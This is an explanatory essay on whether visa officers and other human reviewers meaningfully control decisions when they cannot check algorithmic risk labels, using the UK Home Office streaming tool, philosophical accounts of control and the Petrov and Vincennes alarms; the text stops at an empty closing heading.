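# Can a human reviewer control an AI system's decisions without being able to check its risk labels?

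## The visa officer and the risk label

Government agencies in many countries use algorithms to estimate how likely a person is to break a rule, for example by overstaying a visa or claiming a benefit they aren't entitled to. An official usually sees the estimate as a label, such as "high-risk", and then decides the case. This official is called the system's operator, and a decision that goes against the label is called an override.

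This arrangement is common. *Automating Immigration and Asylum* (Ozkul, 2023) mapped the technologies that European immigration and asylum authorities use. Human caseworkers had a part in every practice it mapped, though their involvement and their knowledge of the whole process varied. Having a person make the decision does not obviously put that person in control, especially when they can reject a risk label but have no way to check it. Governments nonetheless often answer criticism of such systems by citing the caseworker's role as evidence of human control.

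### One application, from form to decision

Suppose a woman in Tunis applied in 2017 for a visa to spend two weeks with her sister in London. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017) describes the steps her application would go through. David Bolt was then the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration, whose office inspects the immigration work of the Home Office, Britain's interior ministry.

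She fills in a form online and pays £87. At a contractor-run visa application centre, she gives her fingerprints and hands over her bank statements, a letter from her employer and any other supporting documents. The contractor sends the papers, or scans of them, to a decision-making centre, which for visitors from Tunis was in Croydon, south London. An assistant there enters the application, and software rates it for risk. An entry clearance officer, the operator in this story, looks at the file and grants or refuses the visa. The applicant receives either a passport with a visa in it or a notice of refusal.

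Much of the officer's decision is a prediction. *An inspection of visit visa operations* (Neal, 2023) summarises the visitor rules as requiring the applicant to show that she will leave at the end of her visit, will not try to live in Britain through repeated visits, will do only what visitors are allowed to do, and can pay for her visit. Bank statements help show whether she has the money, but nothing in the file can prove that she will go home.

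The software's part is also a prediction, and in many systems it has two stages. A formula first turns the applicant's data into a score that estimates her risk. The software then labels her "high-risk" if her score is above a threshold the agency has chosen. If the threshold is 70, an officer who sees only the label can't tell a score of 71 from a score of 99. The label can then determine which queue the file goes into, how senior an official handles it and how long that official may spend on it.

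### How a label goes wrong

A risk label is a false positive if the system flags someone who would have kept the rules, and a false negative if it passes someone who would have broken them. Lowering the threshold for a flag catches more rule-breakers but also flags more people who would have kept the rules.

In an invented example, 1,000 people apply for a visa and 50 of them would overstay. The base rate of overstaying, which is its frequency in the whole group before anyone applies a label, is 5 per cent. The system flags 100 people, of whom 30 would overstay. The other 70 are false positives, and the 20 overstayers it misses are false negatives. The label's precision, the share of flagged people to whom it correctly applies, is 30 per cent. The flag is informative, because a flagged applicant is six times as likely to overstay as an applicant picked at random, but an officer who refused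 everyone with a flag would still be wrong seven times in ten.

Precision also depends on the share of applicants who overstay. Suppose the system still catches 60 per cent of overstayers and wrongly flags about 7 per cent of everyone else, but only 10 of the 1,000 applicants are overstayers. Precision then drops to about 8 per cent, though the officer sees the same red flag.

Calculating any of this for a real system requires data on what the applicants went on to do. The number of refusals can't replace this data, because a refusal records only an officer's opinion of the applicant.

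### Sorting, recommending and deciding

Agencies use risk labels in different ways, and much of the argument about the British system was about how it actually used them. A label may only determine whether a file goes to an experienced or a junior officer and how long the officer spends on it, without affecting the decision. It may also serve as a recommendation, which the officer treats as a reason to grant or refuse the visa and may have to justify going against. Or it may in effect determine the outcome, so that an officer signs every file but the result follows the label regardless of what else the file contains.

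These uses overlap, and an office's written rules don't determine how it uses the label in practice. A label that officially only sorts files can end up deciding cases if the "low-risk" queue moves so fast that nobody reads the files in it. Binns and Veale, in *Is That Your Final Decision?*, discuss the problem this creates for data protection laws with special rules for "solely automated" decisions, since a process may have several stages, some automated and some manual, that each affect the person differently.

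Agreement between officers and the label does not show whether the label influences their decisions. If the label is accurate and the officers are careful, they will mostly agree even if the officers never see the label. A better test is to keep the application the same and change only the label's colour. If the decision changes too, the label is influencing decisions as well as sorting applications.

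### The streaming tool, 2015 to 2020

The software that would have rated the woman from Tunis was called the streaming tool, and the Home Office began rolling it out in 2015. According to Bolt, it used a decision tree, a series of yes/no questions, to rate each application Green for low risk, Amber for medium or Red for high. Staff gave it data on known immigration abuses, such as breaches of visa conditions, and updated it using intelligence and officers' feedback. Croydon staff recalled that temporarily deleting a single question had turned some normally Green cases Amber.

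The colour rating determined how quickly officers had to work. At Croydon a fully trained officer was expected to decide 75 Green visit applications in a day, or 35 Amber, or 25 Red, which comes to roughly six minutes for a Green file and seventeen for a Red one. Amber and Red files required extra checks, which the Home Office called enrichment, such as verifying a document, telephoning an employer or interviewing a sponsor in Britain. Officers also needed a manager's approval before granting a Red application, but refusing one, in line with the rating, triggered no review.

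The immigration minister, Caroline Nokes, told the House of Commons in her *2019 Speech on Visa Processing* that the tool was "used only to allocate applications, not to decide them". She called it an automated flowchart with no machine learning, and said that an officer assessed every application on its merits against the immigration rules. She was replying to the Labour MP Chi Onwurah, who had called the debate after the *Financial Times* reported on the tool that June. Onwurah, whose speech appears in Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 19th June 2019* (2019), thought it ridiculous to defend an algorithm by saying that it made no decisions: "Presumably it is just there to look good." She also pressed the minister on a gap in the answer, because grading people by risk goes beyond allocating work.

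Bolt thought it sensible to divide up so many applications, but saw "a risk that the streaming tool becomes a de facto decision-making tool". He was worried about confirmation bias, an unconscious tendency to look for evidence that fits the rating and discount evidence that does not. The Green files concerned him most, because they were decided fastest and managers checked only the decisions that went against the rating. Staff told him that they understood the rating as a guide. Yet when his inspectors disputed particular decisions, managers "appeared to use the streaming rating to justify the decisions", even though the tool was only supposed to sort applications.

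His figures for visit applications at Croydon in January and February 2017 support more than one conclusion. He gave totals and percentages, which are enough to calculate the numbers of grants and refusals.

| Rating | Applications | Granted (about) | Refused (about) | Share refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green | 13,560 | 13,066 | 494 | 3.6% |
| Amber | 3,662 | 2,969 | 693 | 18.9% |
| Red | 6,421 | 3,120 | 3,301 | 51.4% |

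A Red application was about fourteen times as likely to be refused as a Green one. But officers also granted about 3,120 Red applications in two months, so a Red rating did not mean automatic refusal. Among applications to settle in Britain, officers granted a larger share of the Reds (72 per cent) than of the Ambers (62.5 per cent), though Bolt gave no case numbers for these. The gap between Green and Red is equally consistent with the tool swaying officers and with it picking out weak applications that they would have refused anyway. Because the table counts decisions and not overstays, nobody can use it to calculate the precision of a Red rating.

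Nokes told MPs that, according to the 2017 figures, officers had granted over 51 per cent of the applications marked for further scrutiny. The only similar figure in Bolt's table is the share of Red applications that officers refused, which was 51.41 per cent.

A second inspection, which the Home Office published in February 2020, found little change in the handling of Red files but raised more concern about Green ones. EIN's *Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration calls for greater transparency* quotes its main finding. Inspectors were confident that officers did not refuse Red files automatically, but because Croydon staff put the grant rate for Greens at 99.5 per cent, they found it "less clear" that officers were judging each Green file individually. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of the Home Office’s Network Consolidation Programme*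 also records complaints from officers. Some said that the office relied too much on the tool to identify risk and was "dumbing down" their job. Managers replied that the tool highlighted only known risks and that officers still had to weigh the evidence. At all four centres inspectors visited, however, staff felt that managers were reluctant to let them delay a decision to make further checks.

### What the Home Office admitted and what its critics alleged

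The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity, and Foxglove, a non-profit that campaigns on government and corporate use of technology, challenged the tool in court. They asked for a judicial review, in which a court examines whether a public body has acted lawfully. They filed the case in June 2020, according to Trendall (2020), *Home Office halts use of visa algorithm after legal challenge*.

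In its reply to the second inspection, the Home Office (2020) confirmed that the tool used a list of nationalities, which it described as one of several criteria applied in combination. It would not publish the list or the method, arguing that this would help people game the system and would harm relations with other countries. Bolt accepted that there was a real danger of people gaming the system, but in the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *Inspection report published* (2020) he questioned whether the department had the balance right, given that most applicants only want to know how to make a successful application.

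The claimants made stronger claims than the Home Office, which called nationality "one of several criteria". According to Foxglove's *Home Office says it will abandon its racist visa algorithm*, nationalities on the secret list automatically received a Red rating. Monckton Chambers, whose barristers represented the claimants, lists the legal grounds in *Nikolaus Grubeck and Ciar McAndrew act for JCWI in successful challenge* (2020): direct race discrimination, irrationality (because past refusals helped to keep a nationality on the list) and encouraging confirmation bias in officers.

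Whether the colour influenced decisions mattered legally. British equality law lets a minister authorise closer scrutiny of particular nationalities, and the Home Office relied on such an authorisation. But as UK Human Rights Blog's *Government Scraps Immigration “Streaming Tool” before Judicial Review* (2020) explains, it covered only a "more rigorous examination" of the application. The Home Office could therefore argue that the list was lawful if the colour only sorted files, but the authorisation did not cover letting the colour influence the decision. As evidence that it did, the claimants relied on the gap in grant rates, which is ambiguous for the reasons above, and on Bolt's 2017 report. According to the blog, they said Bolt had found that the tool "had become" a de facto decision-making tool, but he had written only that there was a risk of this happening.

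No judge ruled on these claims. On 3 August 2020 government lawyers wrote that the Home Office would stop using the tool while it redesigned the process, but denied that the tool was discriminatory. The Home Office stopped using it that week. The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants' *We won! Home Office to stop using racist visa algorithm* (2020) says that the decision "effectively concedes the claim". The Home Office said that it did not accept the allegations, and replaced the tool with other ways of routing applications. The nationality list is therefore an admitted fact, but the automatic Red and the effect of the colours on officers' judgment remain allegations, though two inspections give some support to the second.

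Foxglove's director, Cori Crider, argued in The Justice Gap's *Price and prejudice* that an officer with a heavy daily target in the Green queue will not review each file closely, so the claim that the choice of queue makes no difference "just doesn't wash". Lack of time is only part of the difficulty. Even if the officer in Croydon had a whole afternoon for the application from Tunis, the screen would show Red without the grounds. The bank statements are in order and the employer confirms the job by telephone, but neither check reveals whether the software has detected something missing from the papers or made a mistake. The officer can still grant the visa if a manager agrees. Does an officer who can overrule the label, but cannot find out whether it is right, control the decision?

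## What it takes to control a decision

The simplest answer is that the officer controls the decision because they can grant the visa despite the Red rating. On this account, control is a veto, the power to block an outcome that would otherwise go ahead. A veto is at least easy to check for, since an inspector only has to find out whether anything changes when the officer says no.

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish two positions from which a person can block a decision. A person is a gate if the process can't produce a decision until that person acts. A person is a switch if the process runs by default and the person can only stop it or change its result. The visa officer is a gate. A benefits officer who receives a list of payments that software will suspend at midnight, and who may remove names from it, is a switch. A gate doesn't necessarily have more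 control than a switch, because a gate can approve every case. Baum and Laux count a compulsory signature as a gate "however routine" it is, and they regard the right causal position as typically necessary for effective oversight but not sufficient.

A person who can stop a defective result may watch without ever intervening. They make no difference to any particular result, but their watching still has value if they would recognise a defective result and stop it. Someone with the same power to intervene who can't recognise defects lets sound and defective results through alike.

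Some vetoes aren't real. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work or input that a workplace ignores by default, from options that are real but unattractive. The Croydon officers' power to grant a Red application was real, since they used it about 3,120 times in two months, but it was unattractive because it required a manager's approval.

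Air defence systems, which track aircraft and missiles and can shoot them down, are a harder case for the veto account. At least 89 militaries use them. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) catalogued the automated features of 28 such systems and looked closely at four that had brought down airliners or friendly military aircraft. As machines took over more of the work, operators went from actively controlling the system to supervising something too fast and complex for them to deliberate about. Bode and Watts think operators should be able to abort an attack, but that they also need to understand how the system chooses targets and where it tends to go wrong, understand the situation, and be able to scrutinise the machine's choice.

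A study of disasters can't show how often operators catch mistakes. A visa officer also has minutes to decide, while an air defence crew may have seconds. But the extra time would help the officer mainly with the second of these needs. An officer who sees only the word Red won't know how the software arrived at it, no matter how much time they have.

### Steering, and being able to steer elsewhere

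Philosophers of moral responsibility distinguish two kinds of control. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) gives the example of guiding his car to the right when he could have guided it to the left. He has "guidance control" in so far as he actually guides the car, and "regulative control" in so far as he has the power to guide it differently.

Guidance control and regulative control usually go together. Fischer and Mark Ravizza, his coauthor on *Responsibility and Control* (1998), separate them with the example of a driving-school car that has two sets of controls. Sally, the learner, steers to the right. Her instructor is content with this and does nothing, but would have taken over and sent the car right if she had begun to go any other way. Sally has guidance control because she steers the car, but she lacks regulative control because she couldn't have made it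 go anywhere else.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) summarises two conditions for guidance control. The first is that the mechanism that leads to the action must respond to reasons. In a broad enough range of circumstances, it would lead the person to recognise a strong reason to act otherwise and to act on it. An agoraphobic who sees that somebody in the street needs help but can't go out fails this condition. The second is that the mechanism must be the person's own, which excludes brainwashing and similar manipulation.

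The visa officer is more like the instructor than like Sally. The decision already follows the risk label, but the officer can override it, just as the instructor can use a second steering wheel. Suppose the windscreen on the instructor's side is painted over. The instructor can still make the car swerve, but it would be odd to call this guiding the car. Fischer defines regulative control as the power to *guide* the car in a different way. An instructor who can't see the road may lack even that, although the controls still work.

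Fischer's examples of omissions help show when an officer is responsible for missing an error. In one, John sees a child drowning and can't be bothered to help. Unknown to him, sharks would have eaten him before he reached the child. Fischer thinks John may be responsible for not trying to save the child, but not for failing to save it. By the same reasoning, an officer who never telephones the applicant's employer may be responsible for not telephoning, but isn't responsible for missing a mistake in the rating that no call or document would have exposed. The agency also can't rely on that officer to catch such mistakes.

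### A term from the weapons debate

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human intervention. According to Bode and Watts, the civil society organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase in 2013, and it became a focus of United Nations meetings on conventional weapons. The principle is that humans, not computers, should remain in control of decisions to use lethal force and morally responsible for them. The word "meaningful" was meant to exclude arrangements in which a person is present but does little. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven quote Horowitz and Scharre's example of such an arrangement, "merely pushing a button in a reflex when a light goes on".

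The principle won wide support, but policymakers and engineers had no detailed theory of what it meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed two necessary conditions, tracking and tracing, adapted from the two conditions of guidance control. They apply these conditions to a whole system of people, rules and machines, which here includes the visa office as well as its software.

Tracking requires the system to respond to the human moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances. *Meaningful human control* (Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues, 2022) compares it to a thermometer, in which the mercury moves when the temperature changes but not when only the humidity does. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that classic engineering theories of control concentrate on the causal link between a controller and a machine. The tracking condition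 instead concerns mainly whether the machine's behaviour varies with the controller's reasons.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven took the idea of tracking from the philosopher Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge. A method tracks a fact if it would report the fact when present and would not report it when absent. Their example of failure is an image classifier that seemed to tell wolves from huskies perfectly. It was detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, and would have labelled a husky in the snow a wolf.

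The same test works for the woman from Tunis. Whether she will go home is one of the facts that matter under the visitor rules, so we can compare two versions of her, one who will leave after a fortnight and one who plans to stay, and ask whether the office would treat them differently. If nationality alone produced a Red rating, as the claimants against the Home Office alleged, both versions would be Red, and nationality would have the same role as the snow. (The Home Office said that it combined nationality with other criteria.) The officer can correct this only if the two versions also differ in something the officer can find out, and their bank statements might well be identical.

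The reasons a system tracks can be those of its designers or of legislators as well as its operator's, so a visa system might track Parliament's reasons even if the officer understood little of it. The reasons can also be bad. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a commander who knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon in an unlawful attack can have meaningful control over it. Similarly, a ministry that wanted fewer visitors from certain countries, and built its software for that purpose, could be fully in control of an unjust system.

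Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have, and to understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for those effects. The name comes from the way philosophers trace responsibility back in time. A drunk driver may be unable to drive carefully at the moment of the crash and still be responsible, because he chose to drink when he knew he would drive.

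An officer who signs a refusal usually meets the second half of this condition, because the applicant, her lawyer and perhaps a judge will treat the refusal as the officer's doing. The first half is harder to meet. The people who built the software may understand its limits very well, but if they assume that officers make the real decisions, they won't regard the refusals as theirs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe this situation among programmers and military commanders. The programmers know what the machine can't do, and the commanders know they will have to answer for it, but nobody knows both, so the condition fails even though nobody intends any misuse.

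Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, discusses a civilian example from earlier work by Baum and others. Herbert is a personnel manager with the final say over hiring. An accredited system recommends rejecting an applicant called April, and Herbert does so. The system is biased against Black women, but it gives no reasons for its recommendations, and Herbert justifiably believes it is unbiased. Although Herbert had full authority over the outcome, Kozlovski concludes that it is difficult to hold him directly responsible for the discrimination. He has become something like a messenger, able to explain why he trusted the system but not why April was rejected.

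Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven would have some sympathy with the view that Herbert should have asked more questions before he agreed to work this way. They describe a duty, which van den Hoven had proposed in earlier work, to check whether a system will let you do what you ought to do. But they also give designers a duty not to make such checks impossible or unduly hard. If an agency hides the grounds for a label from its own officers, it is hard to blame them for not asking.

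### Four conditions for the person at the screen

Tracking and tracing apply to a system as a whole, and someone far from the visa desk may satisfy either one. Sterz and colleagues instead ask what an individual overseer needs. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that a person oversees effectively if and only if four conditions hold.

Causal power is the ability to make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Epistemic access means knowing enough about the situation, including what might go wrong and what would help. Self-control is the ability to choose a course of action and follow it through, which an exhausted person may lack. Having fitting intentions means wanting to do the job properly. A racist overseer of university admissions who deliberately marks down applicants of colour could meet the first three conditions and still make matters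 worse. Sterz and colleagues argue that these three conditions together amount to moral responsibility, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one with the right intentions.

The officer in Croydon has causal power, though using it in one direction requires a manager's approval. Even if the officer also means well, a target of 75 Green files a day makes self-control less certain, since a person may intend to read carefully and be unable to keep it up. The unexplained label undermines the officer's epistemic access. Perfect knowledge isn't necessary, and the officer knows a good deal, including what the applicant earns, what she wrote on the form, and how to grant or refuse. But the officer doesn't know when the rating is wrong, and so doesn't know when to use the power to depart from it.

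In *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025) gave specialists in psychology and computer science test answers that an AI system had marked, along with a sample solution. The participants had twenty minutes for two exercises with 41 answers each. Many tried to check every answer, which they found ineffective and frustrating. Still, with the sample solution, they had the knowledge to judge whether any given mark was fair. A visa officer has no equivalent for checking a prediction about whether an applicant will go home in three weeks' time.

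The conditions also affect one another. Sterz and colleagues point out that people who expect to have to justify an override may hold back if they think they couldn't explain it well. This fits the Croydon rule on Red files, because an officer who suspects that a rating is wrong but can't say why has little to take to a manager. Lack of knowledge then weakens a power the officer formally has. Some experimental evidence suggests a link in the other direction too. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a human-oversight experiment involving a drone crash, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker causal link to the crash. These findings are about how people felt, and people can feel in control when they aren't.

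That mistake is called the illusion of control, where people believe their choices determine an outcome that doesn't depend on them in the way they suppose. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, warn that badly designed oversight can produce this illusion by making people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the agency to do so. On their account, the capacity to intervene depends on both understanding when to act and having the influence to do so.

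### The argument against the unverified override

Apart from the veto account, all of these treat bare causal power as too little. From what they share one can build an argument about officers who can't check a label:

1. Meaningful control over a decision requires being able to make it come out differently when there is good reason.
2. The main reason to depart from a label is that it is wrong in the case at hand.
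3. Someone who cannot tell right labels from wrong ones cannot make departures follow that reason.
4. So the power to override does not give that person meaningful control over the part of the decision that the label settles.

The last few words limit the conclusion, since the officer may still control everything else in the decision, such as judging whether the applicant can pay for her trip. If a rating only sorts files into queues, as the Home Office maintained, it settles no part of the decision and the conclusion does not apply. Premise 3 is largely a matter of arithmetic, because overrides unrelated to the label's errors fall on right and wrong labels alike. The first two premises are more open to dispute.

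### Is a veto enough after all?

A gatekeeper with full authority over every application could decide by tossing a coin, so that nothing about an applicant affects the outcome. Anyone who equates control with a veto will reject premise 1, but their account implies that this gatekeeper has complete control, because nobody can overrule him.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also note that someone who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept that others will hold him accountable, and can't blame the coin. So the gatekeeper is responsible for his decisions. But they still don't respond to reasons, and his responsibility for choosing the method doesn't change that.

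A defender of the veto could reasonably reply that the gatekeeper has control and is neglecting to use it, since he could put the coin away and read the files. Premise 1 is about what a person is able to do, so it doesn't count against him either. Suppose instead that the files are locked in a cabinet and he has only the coin. He has as much authority as before, but no way of picking out the people who ought to get in. He seems to control only the number of people he admits.

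Fischer's own view poses a different problem for premise 1. He holds that a person can be morally responsible for an action without having been able to do anything else. For example, Matthew sees a child struggling in the water and jumps in to save it. If he had considered walking on, irresistible guilt would have made him jump in anyway. He still deserves praise. Perhaps, then, the control that matters doesn't include the power to change the outcome, and premise 1 is too strong.

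This may be correct for praise and blame. But agencies put officers in charge of decisions partly to catch mistakes, and officers can do that only if the outcome can change. Suppose a child runs into the road on the right, Sally tries to swerve left, and the instructor's controls take the car to the right regardless. Sally would not be to blame, but nobody would rely on her to protect children. Fischer's view also does little to show that the visa officer has control, because guidance control still requires a mechanism that would respond to a good reason if there were one, and the officer can't check the risk label the way Sally could see the road.

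Other critics think "meaningful control" is too vague to build on. Calvert (2025), in *Principles and Framework for the Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, quotes one of them, Ekelhof, who says that "abstract concepts are of little use if they ignore the operational context", and observes that interpretations of the term have been diverging. Kuilman (2025), in *AI that Glitters is not Gold*, objects to both conditions for meaningful control, tracking and tracing. Tracking assumes that designers can identify the relevant reasons, but they are very unlikely to identify all of them. Tracing relies on who caused what and who knew what, and Kuilman doubts that this can settle who is responsible without further norms about who ought to answer for the outcome.

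Some of this work proposes solutions. Calvert derives working principles from the literature and describes a method for scoring how much control each person involved with an automated vehicle can exert over it. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues propose, among other things, that a person's responsibility should match both their ability and their authority to control the system. The visa officer has much more authority to control the system than ability to do so.

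Premise 1 uses only a small part of the disputed concept. Someone could reject tracking and tracing altogether and still think that the gatekeeper with the locked cabinet has no real control. The objection does succeed against a simple yes-or-no answer. Sterz and colleagues treat effectiveness as a matter of degree and leave open how much is enough in a given setting. A real officer has a file, a telephone and some experience, and so falls somewhere between the gatekeeper and the markers with their sample solution. Whether the officer's control is "meaningful" depends on how much control one requires.

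### Good reasons that leave the label alone

Premise 2 concerns the main reason to depart from a label, but there are others. If the woman from Tunis has applied because her sister in London is dying, an officer might think the visit worth the risk even if the rating is right. The officer can weigh that hardship against the risk without being able to check the rating.

The applicant's family ties can enter the decision in two ways. Her children waiting in Tunis are evidence that she will go home, so an officer who considers them is testing the rating against other information. Her sister's illness is a reason to let her come whatever the risk, and of the two, only this kind of reason is an exception to premise 2. Considerations of proportionality, meaning whether a measure is too severe for its purpose, are also exceptions. An officer might respond to a flag with an interview instead of a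 refusal, and a benefits office might keep paying a family while it investigates. Such choices reduce the harm from a wrong label even if nobody discovers the error.

This control is real but limited. In the invented example, 30 of the 100 flagged applicants would overstay and 70 would go home. Suppose that 20 of the 100 have a pressing family reason to travel, and that having one is unrelated to whether an applicant would overstay. An officer who grants those 20 applications admits about 14 people who would go home and 6 who would overstay. About 56 of the other 80 would also go home, but the officer is no better able to identify them than before.

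Even weighing the benefit of a visit against the risk requires some knowledge of the label. Let *p* be the label's precision, which is the probability that a flagged applicant overstays, *H* the harm an overstay would do and *B* the benefit of the visit. Roughly, the officer should grant the visa if *B* is greater than *p* × *H*. The benefit must therefore exceed 30 per cent of the harm if the precision is 30 per cent, but only 8 per cent of it if the precision is 8 per cent. An officer who doesn't know the precision can see that a dying sister is a strong reason to visit but can't tell whether it outweighs the risk.

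The rules may also give a reviewer little freedom to act on such reasons. None of the four requirements in Neal's summary of the visitor rules concerns hardship, and an applicant whose sister is dying still has to show that she will leave the country after her visit. A benefits officer deciding how quickly to stop a payment may have more freedom.

An officer might also depart from a label because it rests on something that shouldn't count, such as ethnicity, even if it predicts well. This reason isn't about accuracy, so it is another exception to premise 2. But officers can act on it only if they know what the label is based on, and Herbert didn't know this.

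Finally, reasons don't always settle what to do. Kozlovski borrows an example from the philosopher Joseph Raz, in which someone must choose between a career in law and one as a clarinettist. Neither is better, but it would be silly to call them exactly equal. An officer weighing a sister's last weeks against a three-in-ten risk of an overstay may face the same kind of choice. If so, two careful officers could decide differently without either being unreasonable. Another philosopher, Ruth Chang, thinks that people in this position can create a reason for one option by committing themselves to it. That idea is less attractive when an official is deciding on a stranger's visa than when someone is choosing a career. The officer still has some discretion, but a rule like Croydon's on Red files gives anyone who finds the reasons evenly matched an incentive to refuse.

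## What it means to be unable to verify a label

Premise 3 concerned someone who can't tell right labels from wrong ones. Telling them apart requires verification, which means using evidence other than the label to find out whether it is right in a given case. A visa officer may be unable to do this because nobody has explained the software, the evidence is in another office, there are too many other files to review, or the evidence doesn't exist. In visa cases, nonexistent evidence is the hardest of these problems to remedy.

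### Depending on a system

The officer's condition is usually called epistemic dependence ("epistemic" means having to do with knowledge). Jeroen van den Hoven gave an early definition in 1998, quoted in *Spotting When Algorithms Are Wrong* (Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, 2022). He wrote that a user depends on a system if she can explain what she did, and why, only by referring to the system. A dependent officer who had refused the woman from Tunis could explain the refusal only by saying that her file was Red. An officer who could explain it by saying that her bank statements didn't match her salary would have what van den Hoven calls "system independent reasons".

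*How to be a responsible slave* (Rooksby, 2009) starts from the philosopher John Hardwig's account of relying on experts. On that account, you depend on an expert when you have good reason to believe something the expert believes but can't assess it yourself, as Hardwig depended on physicists for the theory of relativity. This definition leaves out an officer who distrusts the rating but has nothing else to use. Buijsman and Veluwenkamp therefore drop the requirement of trust and count a user as epistemically dependent on a system if that user would have difficulty verifying its outputs independently.

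Some labels are harder to verify than others. An official who learns only that a case is "suspicious", and has nothing else to consult, depends almost entirely on the label. Dutch benefits officials were once in this position. Recruiters who use HireVue, software that scores recorded job interviews, are less dependent because they could watch the recording, though they seldom have time. Knowing a system's track record helps a little. An officer who learned that 30 per cent of flagged applicants overstay would know roughly how seriously to take a flag, but not which flagged applicants would overstay.

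In *Moral Responsibilities for Systems Development*, van den Hoven warns that people's "cognitive reach exceeds their moral grasp". They make decisions with a computer that they couldn't have made alone, and then can't account for them. He called users "epistemically enslaved" if they also had to decide quickly, without outside help, using fallible software that nobody could fully follow. Rooksby replies that, apart from the time pressure, most of this is true of anyone who takes a car to a mechanic. She also thinks such users keep more independence than he allows. An air traffic controller who sees a plane heading for a runway that her display shows as clear might not believe the display but still act on it, because it is usually more reliable than she is. An officer can likewise act on a Red rating without believing it.

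Rooksby seems right that dependence is ordinary and no fault in itself. But if an agency relies on its officers to catch the software's mistakes, their dependence on the software is a serious handicap. Car owners don't have this problem because they aren't employed to catch the mechanic's mistakes.

### Understanding a system and checking its answer

A system is opaque to people who don't know everything relevant about how it reaches its output. Opacity is different from dependence, but the two are easy to confuse. Koskinen, for instance, argues in *We Have no Satisfactory Social Epistemology of AI-Based Science* that scientists' reliance on AI applications is "blind" because the applications are opaque.

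Buijsman and Veluwenkamp separate understanding an algorithm from being able to check its answers, using the example of an algorithm that flips a coin to decide between A and not-A. Its user can understand it completely, but if she has to choose and has no other information, she still can't tell whether a particular answer is right. Her understanding has some value, because she knows to give the coin no weight, but that leaves her without an answer. Similarly, if a rating were based on nationality alone, an officer who had the list of nationalities would understand the rule perfectly and still not know whether a particular applicant would go home.

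An opaque system's output can still be easy to check. Hardly anyone could follow the calculations by which a neural network classifies a video clip as showing a cat, but anyone can check the result by watching the clip. HireVue's scores can be only partly checked. A recruiter with enough time could watch the interview and judge how well it went, but would still have to predict how well the candidate would do the job. On this view, the scientists' reliance is blind only if they also lack an experiment or another way to test the result.

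### Two alarms

On 26 September 1983, Stanislav Petrov was on duty at a Soviet early-warning centre when its system signalled, with its highest level of certainty, that the United States had launched five nuclear missiles. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, Petrov had 25 minutes before a missile might strike. After five minutes, he decided it was probably a false alarm and reported a malfunction. Sunlight reflecting off the tops of clouds had triggered the warning.

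Petrov had no proof that the alarm was false. Ground radar had detected nothing, but it wouldn't have detected a real launch in the first few minutes either, so he couldn't infer anything from the lack of a detection. He relied partly on his distrust of the system and partly on the thought that nobody would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. The second was independent evidence, meaning information that the system hadn't used and that was relevant to whether it was right.

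A check helps only if its result is more likely when the label is wrong than when it is right, or the reverse. If people who plan to overstay their visas have bank statements as tidy as everyone else's, tidy statements don't help the visa officer, just as the silent radar didn't help Petrov.

The crew of the USS Vincennes, an American cruiser in the Strait of Hormuz, had better evidence than Petrov but, unlike him, acted on a false threat. On 3 July 1988 they mistook an airliner, Iran Air Flight 655, for an Iranian fighter and shot it down, killing all 290 people on board. Admiral William Crowe, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, first said the plane had been diving outside its normal air corridor. The official investigation found that it had been climbing inside the corridor, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

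Much of this information was available on the ship. According to Buijsman and Veluwenkamp, the system first identified the plane as civilian, then as military, because an operator had forgotten to reset its range and it picked up a different aircraft parked at an Iranian base. An operator looked for the flight in the commercial schedule but missed it, partly because of confusion over four time zones, and the ship's sharp turns sent the papers flying. The screens that showed the plane climbing were far from the one that showed its path.

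Bode and Watts add that the ship's combat system had automatically given the airliner a new track number and its old number had gone to an American aircraft landing on a carrier. The captain didn't know this and heard that the plane was descending. A more senior officer in the control room could have checked the altitude but didn't. The crew had about four minutes between first seeing the plane on radar and deciding to fire, and they were fighting Iranian gunboats at the time. The captain of a nearby frigate, the USS Sides, had the same radar data and thought the plane wasn't behaving like a combat aircraft. His specialists recognised its civilian code at almost the moment the Vincennes fired.

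The Pentagon's investigators concluded that the combat system had worked as designed and that telling an airliner from a fighter was the crew's job, so this isn't a clean example of a machine misleading a crew. But it does show that even when evidence exists, it may not reach the person who needs it, or they may not have time to use it. The schedule was in the room and the altitude was on a screen, but nobody combined the two in the four minutes available.

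Visa offices lose evidence in similar ways. *An inspection of overstayers* (Tuckett, 2026) reports on an inspection David Bolt led in 2025. Officers couldn't look up an applicant's past departures from Britain themselves and had to ask another team through a spreadsheet. When that team wrote to verify a document, it waited three days for a reply, sent a reminder, waited three more days and recorded the document as "unable to verify". Over eighteen months, 36,263 such checks on visit applications brought no response. Staff handling student visas said they couldn't realistically read all the documents and still meet their targets. Some officers handling work visas said a file they put aside for further checks didn't count towards their daily total.

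### What more time would not reveal

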